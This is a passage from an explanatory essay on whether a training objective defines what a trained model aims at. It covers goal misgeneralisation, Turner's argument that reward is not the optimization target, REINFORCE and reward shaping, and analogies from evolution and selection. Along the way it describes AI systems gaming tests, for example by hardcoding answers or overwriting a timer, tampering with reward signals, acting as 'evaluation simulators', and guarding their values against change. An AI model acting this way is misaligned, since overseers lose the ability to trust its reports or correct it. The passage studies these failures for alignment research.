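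A better-known problem concerns the model itself. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that many different parameter settings can give a network the same low loss, and that the resulting networks may solve the task in different ways and so behave differently on new data. This would be true even if the objective had a definite value in every possible situation, but we could then say which networks had generalised correctly. If the objective has no definite value on the new data, there is no correct way for them to generalise.

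Even when the data do favour one solution, training may not find it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a result about Bayesian learning, in which solutions gain or lose probability as data come in. Each solution has a score of roughly nℓ + λ log n, where n is the number of examples, ℓ is the average loss and λ measures the solution's complexity. A lower score means a higher probability. Suppose a simple but unintended solution has a loss that is higher by 0.01 and a λ that is lower by 10. With 1,000 examples, the extra loss raises its score by 10 and its simplicity lowers it by about 69, so it is much more probable than the intended solution. It remains more probable until there are about 9,100 examples. Neural networks do not learn in exactly this way, but the result makes it less surprising that a model might learn a simple rule such as "go to red things" instead of a more accurate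 one.

### Rules that can score new cases and labels that can't

If the programmers of the red-door maze wrote its reward rule as code, we can put a blue door in the maze and run the code to see what it returns. If the code checks whether the agent has reached an object of the type "door", it will return 1. If the programmers took a shortcut and had it check for red pixels, it will return 0, even if they named the function "reached_door". Both versions give the same training scores, so we need the code to tell which one the programmers used.

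A rule of this kind is useful in practice because it lets developers score as many new mazes as they like. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that learn in computer-generated grid worlds, where a proxy goal and the intended goal reward similar behaviour in training but not in new environments. The usual training method varies the environments at random and maximises the agent's average score. The alternative is to minimise the agent's largest expected regret, where regret is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score.

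Suppose one maze in a hundred has a blue door and a red object that is not a door. An agent that always goes to red things has an average score of 0.99, which may be high enough for training to stop. But its regret in the unusual mazes is 1, the worst possible. The paper proves that an agent can approximately maximise its average score and still pursue the wrong goal in new environments, but that this cannot happen if it approximately minimises its maximum regret. In the experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than random variation, although they did not always find the minimax policy. Both approaches need a reward function that can score the unusual mazes.

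GPT-3's loss function is also a piece of code, but it needs both the model's probabilities and the token that came next. It works on new prompts as long as somebody supplies that token. In the goldfish example, we have the loss function but not the token. Similarly, an image classifier's loss function needs a label, so it can't be used to determine whether a strange new photograph shows a cat. The maze code is different because it can work out the score from the maze alone.

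Human ratings, like labels, do not exist until somebody gives them. A reward model trained on such ratings is more like code, since it returns a number for any text we give it. This makes the objective definite, but not necessarily sensible. If the reward model assigns a high score to a page of repeated punctuation, producing such pages is part of the objective, even though no human rater ever approved of one.

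*Outer vs inner misalignment*, a forum post by Richard Ngo, notes that one common way of classifying failures requires us to apply the original reward function in the new environment. This is easy enough if an agent has trained at Go against a program and now plays against a person. But if an agent moves from simulations to the real world, or from one task to another, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function, even if human raters provide the scores.

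### The loss the model would have received

A natural reply is that even if nobody scored a case, we can ask what loss the model would have received if the case had been in the training data. The training process would then have an objective that covers new cases, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

The reply works well when there is a fixed procedure for producing labels. Suppose a company pays the same three people to label photographs of animals, gives them written instructions, and uses the label most of them choose. For a new photograph of a lynx, "the label it would have received" has a fairly clear meaning, and the company can find out by asking the three people. Some cases may be borderline, but most ordinary goals have borderline cases too.

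*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes the best attempt at a fixed procedure for a language model. It compares a camera to the whole process by which training data is collected from the world. People write things, some of these reach the internet, and developers download, filter and convert them into tokens. Prompting the model is then like asking what would probably come next in the possible worlds where the prompt had made its way into the training data. This gives an answer for the goldfish sentence even if nobody has written it, because we can consider who might have written it and how they would have continued.

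But we still have to decide what counts as the same data collection procedure. OpenAI filtered the web crawl by its similarity to text that it considered high-quality, which reduced the crawl from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. If the filter would have removed the biologist's article, should we imagine a different article or a different filter? The crawl also covered only the years from 2016 to 2019. We could keep those dates and ask how somebody might have continued the sentence then, or we could continue the crawl and ask how somebody would continue the sentence today. OpenAI's actual data collection is consistent with both.

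*Conditioning Predictive Models* tentatively suggests that language models at the time usually treated a document with a future date as something written in the present, though the evidence was thin. One OpenAI model often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic if they carried a date after 2022, even when it had classified the same articles as authentic with earlier dates. But the pattern was inconsistent, and the model might classify an article as inauthentic with the date 2050 and as authentic again with the date 2100. So we cannot determine the training process's objective by finding out how the model extended it beyond the training data. The model may not have extended it coherently, and even if it had, we would have learned the model's objective rather than the training process's.

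Developers can make training cover more cases. They could attach a date and an address to each document, or train on documents in chronological order, so that the model always has to predict text written later than anything it has seen. Training would then have scored the model on predicting future text. But if the longest gap between documents is a month, the scores will not determine how to handle a gap of twenty years.

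The counterfactual reply faces a bigger problem when there is no fixed procedure. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. All the training labels are right. The system then encounters code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. It could give the correct label or the label the engineer would give, and both policies are optimal on the training data.

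The label this code would have received may depend on how we imagine the engineer checking it. The engineer might have labeled it "correct" after the usual ten minutes, but "incorrect" after a week, or after a colleague pointed to the line with the fault. If the system gives "incorrect" a probability of 0.9, its loss is 2.30 under the first label and 0.11 under the second. The company had no reason to choose between these ways of checking during training, because the engineer would have given each training example the same label either way.

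Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution. In such an environment, a training method that is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. In particular, it may produce an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answers that the evaluator would believe. This can happen even if the evaluator made no mistakes in training, so perfect feedback is not enough by itself to prevent it. Real training methods tend to favour simpler solutions, so the theorem doesn't establish how likely these failures are.

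Bad feedback would remove some of the ambiguity. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then every agent that performs optimally will be an evaluation simulator. This is because training rewards the agent for following the evaluator's opinion even when that opinion is wrong.

The evaluation simulator has the wrong goal if the objective of training was to give correct answers. But if the objective was to give answers that the evaluator would approve, the simulator has exactly the right goal, and the developers chose the wrong objective. Asking what the loss would have been does not help us decide between these descriptions, because the answer depends on which procedure we imagine.

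Barman and colleagues raise a similar objection to the idea that a model's training objective works like a disposition, which covers new cases as well as old ones. The sceptic can ask why we should think it is a disposition to add rather than to "quadd". I think this objection is weaker than it seems when a real procedure is still running, since we can try the procedure on a new case and see what happens. But it is a good objection if all we have is a list of old labels.

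A hypothetical loss is also an odd way to describe what training was aiming at, because the loss the model would have received on a new case had no effect on its parameters. We can judge the model by that loss, just as a teacher can test students with a question that was never in the textbook, but it can't explain why the model turned out as it did.

### Four meanings of "loss"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "loss" itself. The AI researcher Alex Turner distinguishes four things that people use it for.

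"The loss function" can mean the physical process that computes the loss on particular machines during training, or the mathematical function that this process is supposed to compute. The two usually agree, but they can differ. In Java, for example, adding 1 to the integer 2,147,483,647 gives −2,147,483,648. If a programmer used that code to grade a model's sums, the physical process would reward the model for giving this wrong answer, even though the intended function is ordinary addition.

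People also say that a loss function represents a human goal, or is aligned with it, such as writing good novels. Turner thinks we should stop talking this way because it is too vague. It might mean that a model can get a low loss only by writing a good novel. It might mean that, in some idealised version of the problem, the text with the lowest loss is the kind found in good novels. Or it might mean that training with this loss produces a model that writes good novels when asked. Any of these could be true without the others. For instance, a model that learns to predict the text of existing novels may become good at writing new ones, although the loss function measures only how well it predicts the old ones. Turner suggests saying directly how we want the model to think and behave, and why we expect the training to produce that.

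Finally, people say that a model wants to minimise its loss. Only this usage describes something a model might care about, and Turner argues that it still needs to be more precise. A model might want a low number in the computer memory that stores the loss. Or it might want its predictions to match what really comes next, and use the loss function to decide which errors are worse. The first kind of model would willingly overwrite the stored number with zero, but the second would have no reason to, because doing so wouldn't make its predictions more accurate.

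The physical computation and the mathematical function can both play a part in what a model wants, but neither is a complete goal. The physical computation normally stops when training ends, so a model that cared about it would need some view about what to do once there is no number to lower. The mathematical function still exists after training, but it needs inputs. If our model cares about making accurate predictions, we still need to know whether it would prefer "seconds" or "months".

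## Is reward what a trained model aims at, or only what shapes it?

Reward seems a more natural thing to want than a low loss. People and animals want rewards, and reinforcement learning textbooks often describe the agent's job as maximising reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists a strong version of this idea, the reward hypothesis, among the field's dogmas. The hypothesis holds that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising a reward signal.

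The hypothesis is about whether rewards can express goals. It leaves open whether an agent that learns from rewards will come to want them. Alex Turner argued in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) that such an agent usually will not.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, it would rather get the reward that normally comes from eating pizza than eat the pizza and get no reward. This definition is about choices, so a model can meet it without representing reward explicitly or searching for ways to get reward. Turner claimed that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake, and that a reward function is not a kind of utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are. Both claims depend on what a learning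 algorithm does with a reward.

### One update

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced a family of algorithms called REINFORCE. PPO, a 2017 algorithm widely used to train language models, is a fairly small variation on REINFORCE.

Take a policy with a single parameter w that chooses between two actions, A and B. It chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), so w = 0 makes the two equally likely. For this policy, the REINFORCE rule changes w after each choice by

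Δw = α(r − b)(y − p).

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward, and y is 1 if the policy chose A and 0 if it chose B. The baseline b can be 0 for now. The factor y − p is positive after A and negative after B, so a positive reward makes the action the policy just took more likely.

Suppose choosing A gives a reward of 1, choosing B gives 0, and the learning rate is 1. If the policy chooses A, w rises by 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, which raises the probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.62. If it chooses B, the reward is 0 and nothing changes. Each happens half the time, so the expected update is 0.25, which would raise the probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.56.

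The expected reward of this policy is p, and its slope with respect to w is p(1 − p), which is also 0.25. Williams proved the general result that, with a single learning rate, the average REINFORCE update equals the learning rate times the gradient of expected reward, although the algorithm never computes an estimate of that gradient.

In the update rule, reward only scales the change. Doubling both rewards has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Reward is also not an input to the policy, since the formula for p contains w but not r.

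The baseline makes it harder still to read the rewards as a measure of what the policy will value. Williams allows b to be any number that does not depend on the action the policy has just taken:

| Baseline | Update after A | Update after B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With a baseline of 1, the policy learns only when it chooses B, but on average it still moves towards A as fast as it would without a baseline.

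*Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a forum post, describes what training would be like for a conscious model. The model would repeatedly wake up without memories, act for a while and lose consciousness, with slightly different inclinations each time, and it would never receive a reward. This is accurate for plain REINFORCE, but some systems do give the policy information about reward. In many actor-critic systems, the component that predicts reward shares parameters with the one that chooses actions. Decision transformers, which generate actions the way language models generate text, take reward as an explicit input.

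### The robot and the button

Turner's argument starts from credit assignment, the part of learning that identifies which earlier computations led to a reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. Suppose you go out for pizza with friends after work. Before the first bite, you thought that seeing your friends would be fun, that the pizza shop was nearby and, once the slice was near your mouth, that it was time to bite. The taste triggers reward in your brain, which strengthens these thoughts even though none of them was about reward.

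If you had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and after enough such meals you might come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this can happen, but claims that rewards do not automatically produce thoughts about reward. An agent that already makes decisions for the sake of reward is therefore much more likely to become a reward optimizer than one that doesn't.

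Now suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. At those moments, the robot's network is probably processing information about trash and cans. The updates therefore strengthen rules such as "if there is trash in the centre of the picture, grab it". Later, the robot becomes capable enough to work out what the button does. It could seize the button and press it all day, which would make it ever more inclined to press the button. But its decisions still come from the rules that training has strengthened, and those are about trash. If it cares about trash being in the can, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that neglects the trash. (Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope remarked that the robot might want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. That would be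 a way of seeking power, not reward.)

This argument gives good reason to think that reward need not become the model's goal, but much weaker reason to think that it won't. The first claim follows from the update rule. The second depends on what the network was computing when the rewards arrived, which we can't determine from the algorithm. Turner asks why an early agent in a blue room would think "putting trash away leads to reward" any more than "putting trash away leads to a blue wall". One answer is that the wall is blue only in that room, whereas every task an agent trains on has a reward. Turner grants a version of this, saying that if an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, all of its tasks could strengthen thinking about reward, while the skills specific to each task would be strengthened only occasionally. But the same training would also strengthen a general habit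 of doing the current task, so we can't tell from the variety of tasks alone which of the two the agent will learn.

### What convergence theorems guarantee

Some learning algorithms have been proven to find an optimal policy, one that collects as much reward as possible. This might seem to guarantee that a well-trained agent will go after reward wherever it is.

A standard example is value iteration, which keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each state and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours. Suppose a reward of 100 is ten steps away and the discount factor is 0.9. The high value spreads back through the table one step at a time, shrinking by a tenth at each step, and is still about 35 when it reaches the agent's current state. Staying put and earning 1 per step forever is worth only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the optimal policy is to head for the distant reward.

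In Turner's version, the distant reward is a drug on the other side of the world. If the theorems applied to people, the way we learn would force all of us to go and take it. They do not apply, because they require the algorithm to keep updating its estimates for every state and action. A learner in the real world could do this only by trying everything, and a robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

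A large reward has little effect if the policy almost never encounters it. Suppose that in the two-action example A now earns 100 and B earns 1, but the policy's probability p of choosing A is only one in a million. The expected update is (100 − 1) × p(1 − p), or about 0.0001. The agent would typically make hundreds of thousands of choices before the reward of 100 had any effect.

A capable agent might deliberately avoid a reward that would change what it cares about. Turner imagines an agent that has always received a reward of 1 for finding raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it cares about raspberries and can foresee that the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, it will stay out of the maze. A critic objected that an agent able to predict how a reward will change it must also be able to predict the reward, and that a planning system such as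 EfficientZero would go for the blueberry. That is probably right about EfficientZero, which plans by estimating future reward. But an agent can predict a reward without choosing its actions to get it, just as many people avoid a drug because they believe it would feel wonderful.

Turner later added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE. These methods adjust the policy directly in response to rewards, without learning a model of the environment to plan with.

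### Different rewards for the same task

A common engineering practice supports the second claim, that reward functions do not express how good outcomes are. When an agent has to do many things right before it earns any reward, engineers often add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong. Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for riding towards its goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

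Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without causing this problem. They give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the following bonus to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gets a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential but loses the same amount (apart from discounting) when it goes back, so it no longer gains reward by riding in circles.

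Consider a bicycle on a short path. It has to move forward three times, at a cost of 1 each time, and then makes a final move to the goal, which earns 100. It can also go back, which costs 1. There is no discounting, so γ = 1. We could add a flat bonus of 3 for each of the three forward moves. Or we could give the four places on the path potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal a potential of 0. This also adds 3 for each forward move, but it subtracts 3 for each move back. A detour means going one place forward and back again:

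| Route | Original total | With the flat bonus | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour first | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten detours first | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the flat bonus, the bicycle scores higher the more detours it makes. The potential-based bonus adds 9 to the score of every route, so the shortest route is still the best.

The general proof works in the same way. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When we add up the bonuses along any route, the potential of each state in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the starting state's potential, Φ(s), is left, and it is subtracted, so the new value is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This subtracts the same amount from every action available in s, so the best action doesn't change.

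The choice of potentials does affect how easily an agent learns. In the bicycle example, the best possible totals from the four places are 97, 98, 99 and 100. If we use these as the potentials, every forward move earns 0, every move back earns −2, and the final move to the goal earns 100 − 100 = 0. The agent can tell a good move from a bad one immediately, without first finding the goal. A badly chosen potential can slow learning.

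Changing an agent's initial estimates can replace shaping rewards. Eric Wiewiora proved that, for several algorithms that learn estimates of Q, an agent whose initial estimates come from the potential makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives the shaping rewards. In REINFORCE, the potential can act as a baseline. If the algorithm credits each action with all the reward that follows it, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from that total regardless of the action, so the average update stays the same.

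### A schedule or a goal?

Turner takes examples like these to show that a reward function is a reinforcement schedule, a plan for which behaviour to strengthen, when, and by how much. The last version of the bicycle task fits this description very well, because reaching the goal earns 0 even though the engineers clearly wanted it reached.

However, we could also say that a reward function does specify a goal, and that the same goal can be written in many ways, just as 20°C and 68°F are the same temperature. Similarly, doubling all of somebody's utilities, or adding five to each, doesn't change what they prefer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result of Ng and colleagues by characterising all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies. On this reading, the goal is whatever the reward functions related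 by these changes have in common. Shaping is then no objection to treating reward as a goal, since it only shows that we shouldn't take the individual numbers literally.

The equivalence-class reading has a drawback, because whether two reward functions are equivalent can depend on the environment. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that is not potential-based may lead to a worse policy, unless we know more about the environment. Suppose the bicycle path is one-way. The flat bonus is then harmless, because the bicycle can't go back to collect it twice. If the agent trains on one-way paths and later rides on a path where it can turn round, two reward functions that were equivalent in training no longer are. Similarly, reaching doors and reaching red objects can amount to the same goal in the training maze but different goals in a later one.

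An equivalence class also describes only what the best possible policy would do, and training usually stops before reaching that policy. Two reward functions from the same class can therefore produce different models after the same amount of training. So a reward function can define success at a task, at least for a specified range of environments, but we can't infer from that definition what a model trained on it will pursue. To predict that, it is more useful to think of the reward function as a reinforcement schedule.

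Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions tend to combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. The bicycle's flat bonus is a simple case. The engineers wanted the bicycle to reach the goal, thought that moving forward would help, and ended up rewarding movement.

In the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), King Midas asks a genie to turn everything he touches into gold, and the genie does exactly that, including to the king's daughter. The story illustrates a badly written specification well, but it assumes that someone is already there to carry the specification out. REINFORCE, by contrast, changes a policy, which may or may not end up working towards what the reward function measures.

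The forum post *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states from success metrics. It agrees with Turner that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such, but it rejects the view that reward merely instills dispositions in them. People are born with very few target states and learn most of them from feedback. A success metric could therefore affect an agent's goals by determining which target states the agent acquires, even if a high score is not one of them. This seems a reasonable description of learning, though it still leaves the reward outside the model.

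### Systems that do pursue reward

Some systems are designed to pursue reward. The clearest case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would take control of its reward signal and keep it high forever. But nobody could build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computation, and Turner doubts that real training methods become more like it as they improve.

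For example, a developer who wants better answers from a language model might generate sixteen answers to each question and return the one that a reward model scores highest. The language model needs no information about the reward model, but the whole system selects its output for reward every time somebody uses it.

The writer Gwern, Turner's most persistent critic on this point, argued that reward is the target of DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. AlphaZero chooses a move by simulating how the game might continue. It cannot follow most of these continuations to the end, so a neural network estimates how promising the positions are. Turner replied that the network has only learned from past rewards, so searching over its estimates does not make the system aim at reward rather than at something that accompanied reward in the past, such as capturing pieces.

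Gwern answered that more search corrects such mistakes. If capturing a piece leads to a loss, a deep enough search will find the loss. With unlimited search, AlphaZero would play perfectly even with a poor network, so the network only saves time. Such programs are also known for giving up pieces or territory when ahead, because this makes victory more certain and the reward does not depend on the margin. Gwern's argument is the stronger one, at least for systems that do a lot of search. But AlphaZero optimises the result that the rules of the game assign to a final position. It does not consider moves that would change a number in the computer's memory, because the games it simulates contain no such moves. It therefore pursues what its reward function measures and cannot pursue the reward signal separately.

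Gwern's other objection applies even to REINFORCE, because a model-free algorithm can produce a policy that keeps adapting to rewards after its parameters are frozen. Suppose there are two levers, and the left one usually pays out. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever, and if we freeze the network and swap the levers, it keeps pulling the left one. We could instead train a recurrent network, which has a memory, by showing it the rewards it has received so far and swapping the levers from time to time. If we then freeze this network and swap the levers again, it will pull the wrong lever a few times before changing to the other one.

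The best time to change levers depends on how likely a swap was to begin with. Suppose the good lever pays out three times in four and the bad one once in four. A failure is three times as likely if the levers have been swapped. If the odds of a swap start at 1 to 200, four failures in a row bring them to 81 to 200, and a fifth brings them to 243 to 200, which makes the other lever more likely to pay out. This ignores the small chance of another swap in the meantime. A recurrent network can learn to behave as though it were doing this calculation, even though REINFORCE has no model of the levers.

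This is a serious objection to any general claim that policy gradient methods cannot produce agents that pursue reward. The frozen network passes Kenton and colleagues' test for being an agent. It is harder to say whether the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the levers have no task apart from the reward, so we cannot offer the network one without the other.

Evidence from people does not clearly support either side. Most people don't seek out the most rewarding drug available, and Turner takes this as evidence that agents that learn from reward do not generally pursue it. But the brain may not be a pure reinforcement learner, in which case human behaviour is weaker evidence about AI. Others have replied that people do pursue reward, but badly, and that the spread of sweet and fatty food shows what happens when reward becomes easy to get. Turner also thinks that most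 people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over pizza without the pleasure. So even on Turner's account, people seem to be reward optimizers to some extent.

### Whose target?

Much of the disagreement goes away if we distinguish the target of the learning algorithm from the target of the policy, rather than talking about "the agent's" target. A commenter suggested this distinction in a discussion of Turner's argument, and complained that Turner's title phrase suggests there is only one target. Williams was writing about learning when he described the objective of a reinforcement learning system as finding the parameters with the highest expected reward. That objective is compatible with a policy that has never represented reward.

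This is easy to miss because "optimised for", "optimising for" and "optimal for" sound alike. After enough updates, our two-action policy chooses A almost every time. Like Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap, it has been optimised for a result but isn't optimising for anything, because it contains only one number, which makes A likely. It is also close to optimal for reward, because no other policy would earn much more. If we now reward B instead, the policy is no longer close to optimal, although its history has not changed.

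Even the phrase "the algorithm's target" can be misleading, because REINFORCE by itself fails several of the tests for having an aim, for much the same reasons as gradient descent on a loss.

Another response to Turner attributes the goal of getting high reward to the people who design the algorithms. Researchers who develop reinforcement learning methods want a method that reliably turns a reward function into a policy that scores well, with little data and computing power and in many domains. They usually don't care much about any particular reward, since they could write an ordinary program to win at many Atari games. Dreamer, a general-purpose method that learns a model of its environment, came out of this kind of work. The response predicts that a Dreamer agent trained to find cheese in a maze would look more like a reward maximiser than an agent trained with a method that was just good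 enough for the experiment.

Researchers develop learning algorithms, and competition among researchers favours the algorithms that get high rewards. So reward is part of the researchers' goals, but only in a limited way, because they want high scores as evidence that their methods work. Few of them would be pleased if an agent got its score by overwriting a number in memory.

### What Turner changed

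By 2025, language models had become notorious for reward hacking, such as writing code that passed tests without doing what the user had asked for. Many people took this as evidence that Turner had been wrong. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner replied that the term covers two different things. One is gaming the specification, which means finding an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing the expected answers into the code so that it passes every test. The other is optimizing reward, which means trying to increase the reward for its own sake, perhaps by rewriting the reward function to return the largest possible number or by searching for whatever input the reward model scores highest.

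Turner also divided the original argument into three claims:

- Reward is not the optimization target by definition.
- In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily optimise the reward signal.

Turner stands by the first two as philosophical points that no experiment with language models would overturn. The third is a prediction, and Turner thought the evidence so far supported it. That evidence included an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model hardly ever did.

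A model's written reasoning does not settle the third claim. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. It may also be aiming at reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. Turner argued against only the last of these possibilities.

Turner withdrew one argument from 2022, that reward could become an agent's main goal only early in training, when the agent would not yet know what reward was. People, for comparison, come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But a language model has read about reinforcement learning before it gets its first reward. It may therefore have thoughts about reward from the start, and on Turner's account of credit assignment, training can strengthen them. This is a large concession,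 since the example of the robot with the button was convincing mainly because the robot was thinking only about trash.

Turner gave two more reasons for considering reward optimizers more likely than before. Models may have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems always seek reward, and may act accordingly. It also now seemed fairly easy to deliberately train or prompt a language model to prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to. Turner still expected that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously, and published two predictions with criteria for judging them.

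The first prediction would fail if a published result showed a trained system choosing to get reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks. The system would have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and the behaviour would have to come from standard training, not from instructions or examples that told it to maximise reward. The second prediction would fail only if there were also evidence that the behaviour did not come from stereotypes about AI. For example, researchers might reproduce it in a model that had never read about AI, or show that reinforcement learning alone was responsible.

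These criteria are much clearer than most of the debate, but they depend on distinguishing reward tampering from specification gaming, which is not always easy. One commenter mentioned a model that had to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it reported zero, which could count as either. Another suggested picturing a chain from events in the world, through the measurements that go into the reward function, to the number it outputs. On this view, the timer is an input, like a camera, so changing it is specification gaming. In the red-door maze, an agent that painted a wall to look like a door would be interfering with an input, while one that replaced a stored 0 with a 1 would be interfering with the output.

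Some readers doubted the difference matters much in practice. A model that wants whatever an untampered reward function would score highly may behave like one that wants the reward number itself, except on the rare occasions when it could overwrite that number. Those occasions would be more common if companies kept training their models during use. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking models as one of several kinds that pursue things closely connected with their own selection.

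The definition of inner alignment depends on whether the goal of training is the reward signal or the outcome that the reward function was written to score. Turner remarked in 2022 that an algorithm that reliably produced reward optimizers would, in a literal sense, solve the inner alignment problem, because the model would be optimising the signal that trained it. But in the maze, an agent could store a 1 as its reward signal without going to a door. That agent would be inner aligned if the goal of training was the signal, but not if the goal was to reach a door.

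## Does being selected for a result mean that the result was aimed at?

Training favours parameters that lead to high scores, so high scores might seem to be its goal. Natural selection has likewise produced complicated things that do well by a simple measure, and AI researchers disagree about what follows from this.

### The evolution analogy

The simplest measure of an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves. Kaj Sotala gives an example in the forum post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. If 1% of a moth's young survive to breed, and each survivor has 300 offspring on average, the moth's fitness is 3. A gene for dark wings that raises the survival rate to 1.33% gives its carriers a fitness of about 4. If the two types start equally common, dark moths will make up almost 90% of the population after seven generations. Inclusive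 genetic fitness also counts the help that carriers of a gene give to others who carry it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have both used an analogy with evolution to warn about advanced AI. Evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness, but most humans don't pursue it, and many use contraception. So, on this argument, if we optimise an AI system for some result, we shouldn't expect the system to pursue that result. In Soares's version, our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became clever enough to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to do these things for the sake of their genes.

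Turner used the same example for a different purpose. Some people argue that reinforcement learning must produce agents that want reward, because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. If that inference were valid, evolution would have produced humans who want genetic fitness. So the example can be used to warn that models may not pursue what their developers train them for, or to question whether they will pursue reward.

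A single counterexample is enough to refute the inference from "selected for X" to "wants X", but it can't establish how often or how badly what a system wants differs from what it was selected for. In the discussion of the post, Sotala distinguished a weak version of the analogy, on which we have no particular reason to expect a trained goal to survive a large change of circumstances, from a strong version, on which we have reason to expect behaviour so different that the original goal becomes unrecognisable. Sotala accepts only the weak version. The main critic in the discussion replied that the argument for inner misalignment needs only the weak version.

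Both versions usually start from the premise that evolution was optimising humans for something. This could mean only that some traits spread because they helped their carriers reproduce, or that reproduction was a target, which humans have hit or missed.

### What a sorting toy selects for

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. Sober's 1984 essay *Force and disposition in evolutionary theory* illustrates this with a child's toy, a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of discs with holes in them. The holes get smaller from top to bottom, so shaking the toy sends only the smallest balls to the bottom. All the smallest balls happen to be black, so there is selection *of* both small balls and black balls. But there is selection *for* smallness only, because the balls get through on account of their size, not their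 colour.

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, says that there is selection for a trait in a biological population if and only if having the trait causes organisms in that population to reproduce more successfully. Selection of a trait requires only that organisms with the trait have a higher average fitness than those without it. For example, hearts pump blood and make thumping noises. If animals with hearts out-reproduce animals without them, pumping and thumping both become more common, but only pumping helped the animals reproduce. Similarly, a gene with two effects can spread because of one of them, even if the other does some harm.

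The toy, like a sieve, has no aims, so selection for a result, in Sober's sense, does not imply that anything aimed at that result. Price's *The Nature of Selection* (1995) deliberately leaves aims out of its definition of selection. Price wanted one concept to cover a person picking out apples, crystals forming in a solution and animals breeding. He counts a process as selection whenever the amounts of different things it leaves behind are non-randomly related to some property those things had beforehand. He compares this to the definition of information in communication theory, which ignores what messages mean.

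Price describes a prospector who collects rocks in which gold is easy to see. The same rocks contain silver, which is hard to see, so the prospector's bag also ends up with more silver than a random sample would. Suppose, going beyond Price, that the prospector wants only silver and uses the gold as a sign of it. The prospector then selects rocks for their gold, but the aim is to get silver. So even when a person does the selecting, what they select for can differ from what they want.

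### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that selection could be *for* one trait rather than another unless a mind was involved. His London Review of Books essay *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings* discusses the arches that hold up a dome. Such arches always leave roughly triangular spaces between them, called spandrels, which painters have often decorated. We could not tell from the building alone whether the arches were there for the sake of the spandrels or the spandrels were a by-product of the arches. According to Fodor, the spandrels are the by-product because the architect had the dome in mind.

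Darwin explained natural selection by comparing it to animal breeding. Breeders who want more milk or better wool often also get animals with floppy ears or curly tails, but because breeders have minds, we can ask them which of these they wanted. Natural selection has no mind, so we can't learn in the same way whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. Fodor knew of no version of the theory of natural selection that could settle this.

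Sober reconstructs the argument for two traits, T and T*, that always occur together in a population:

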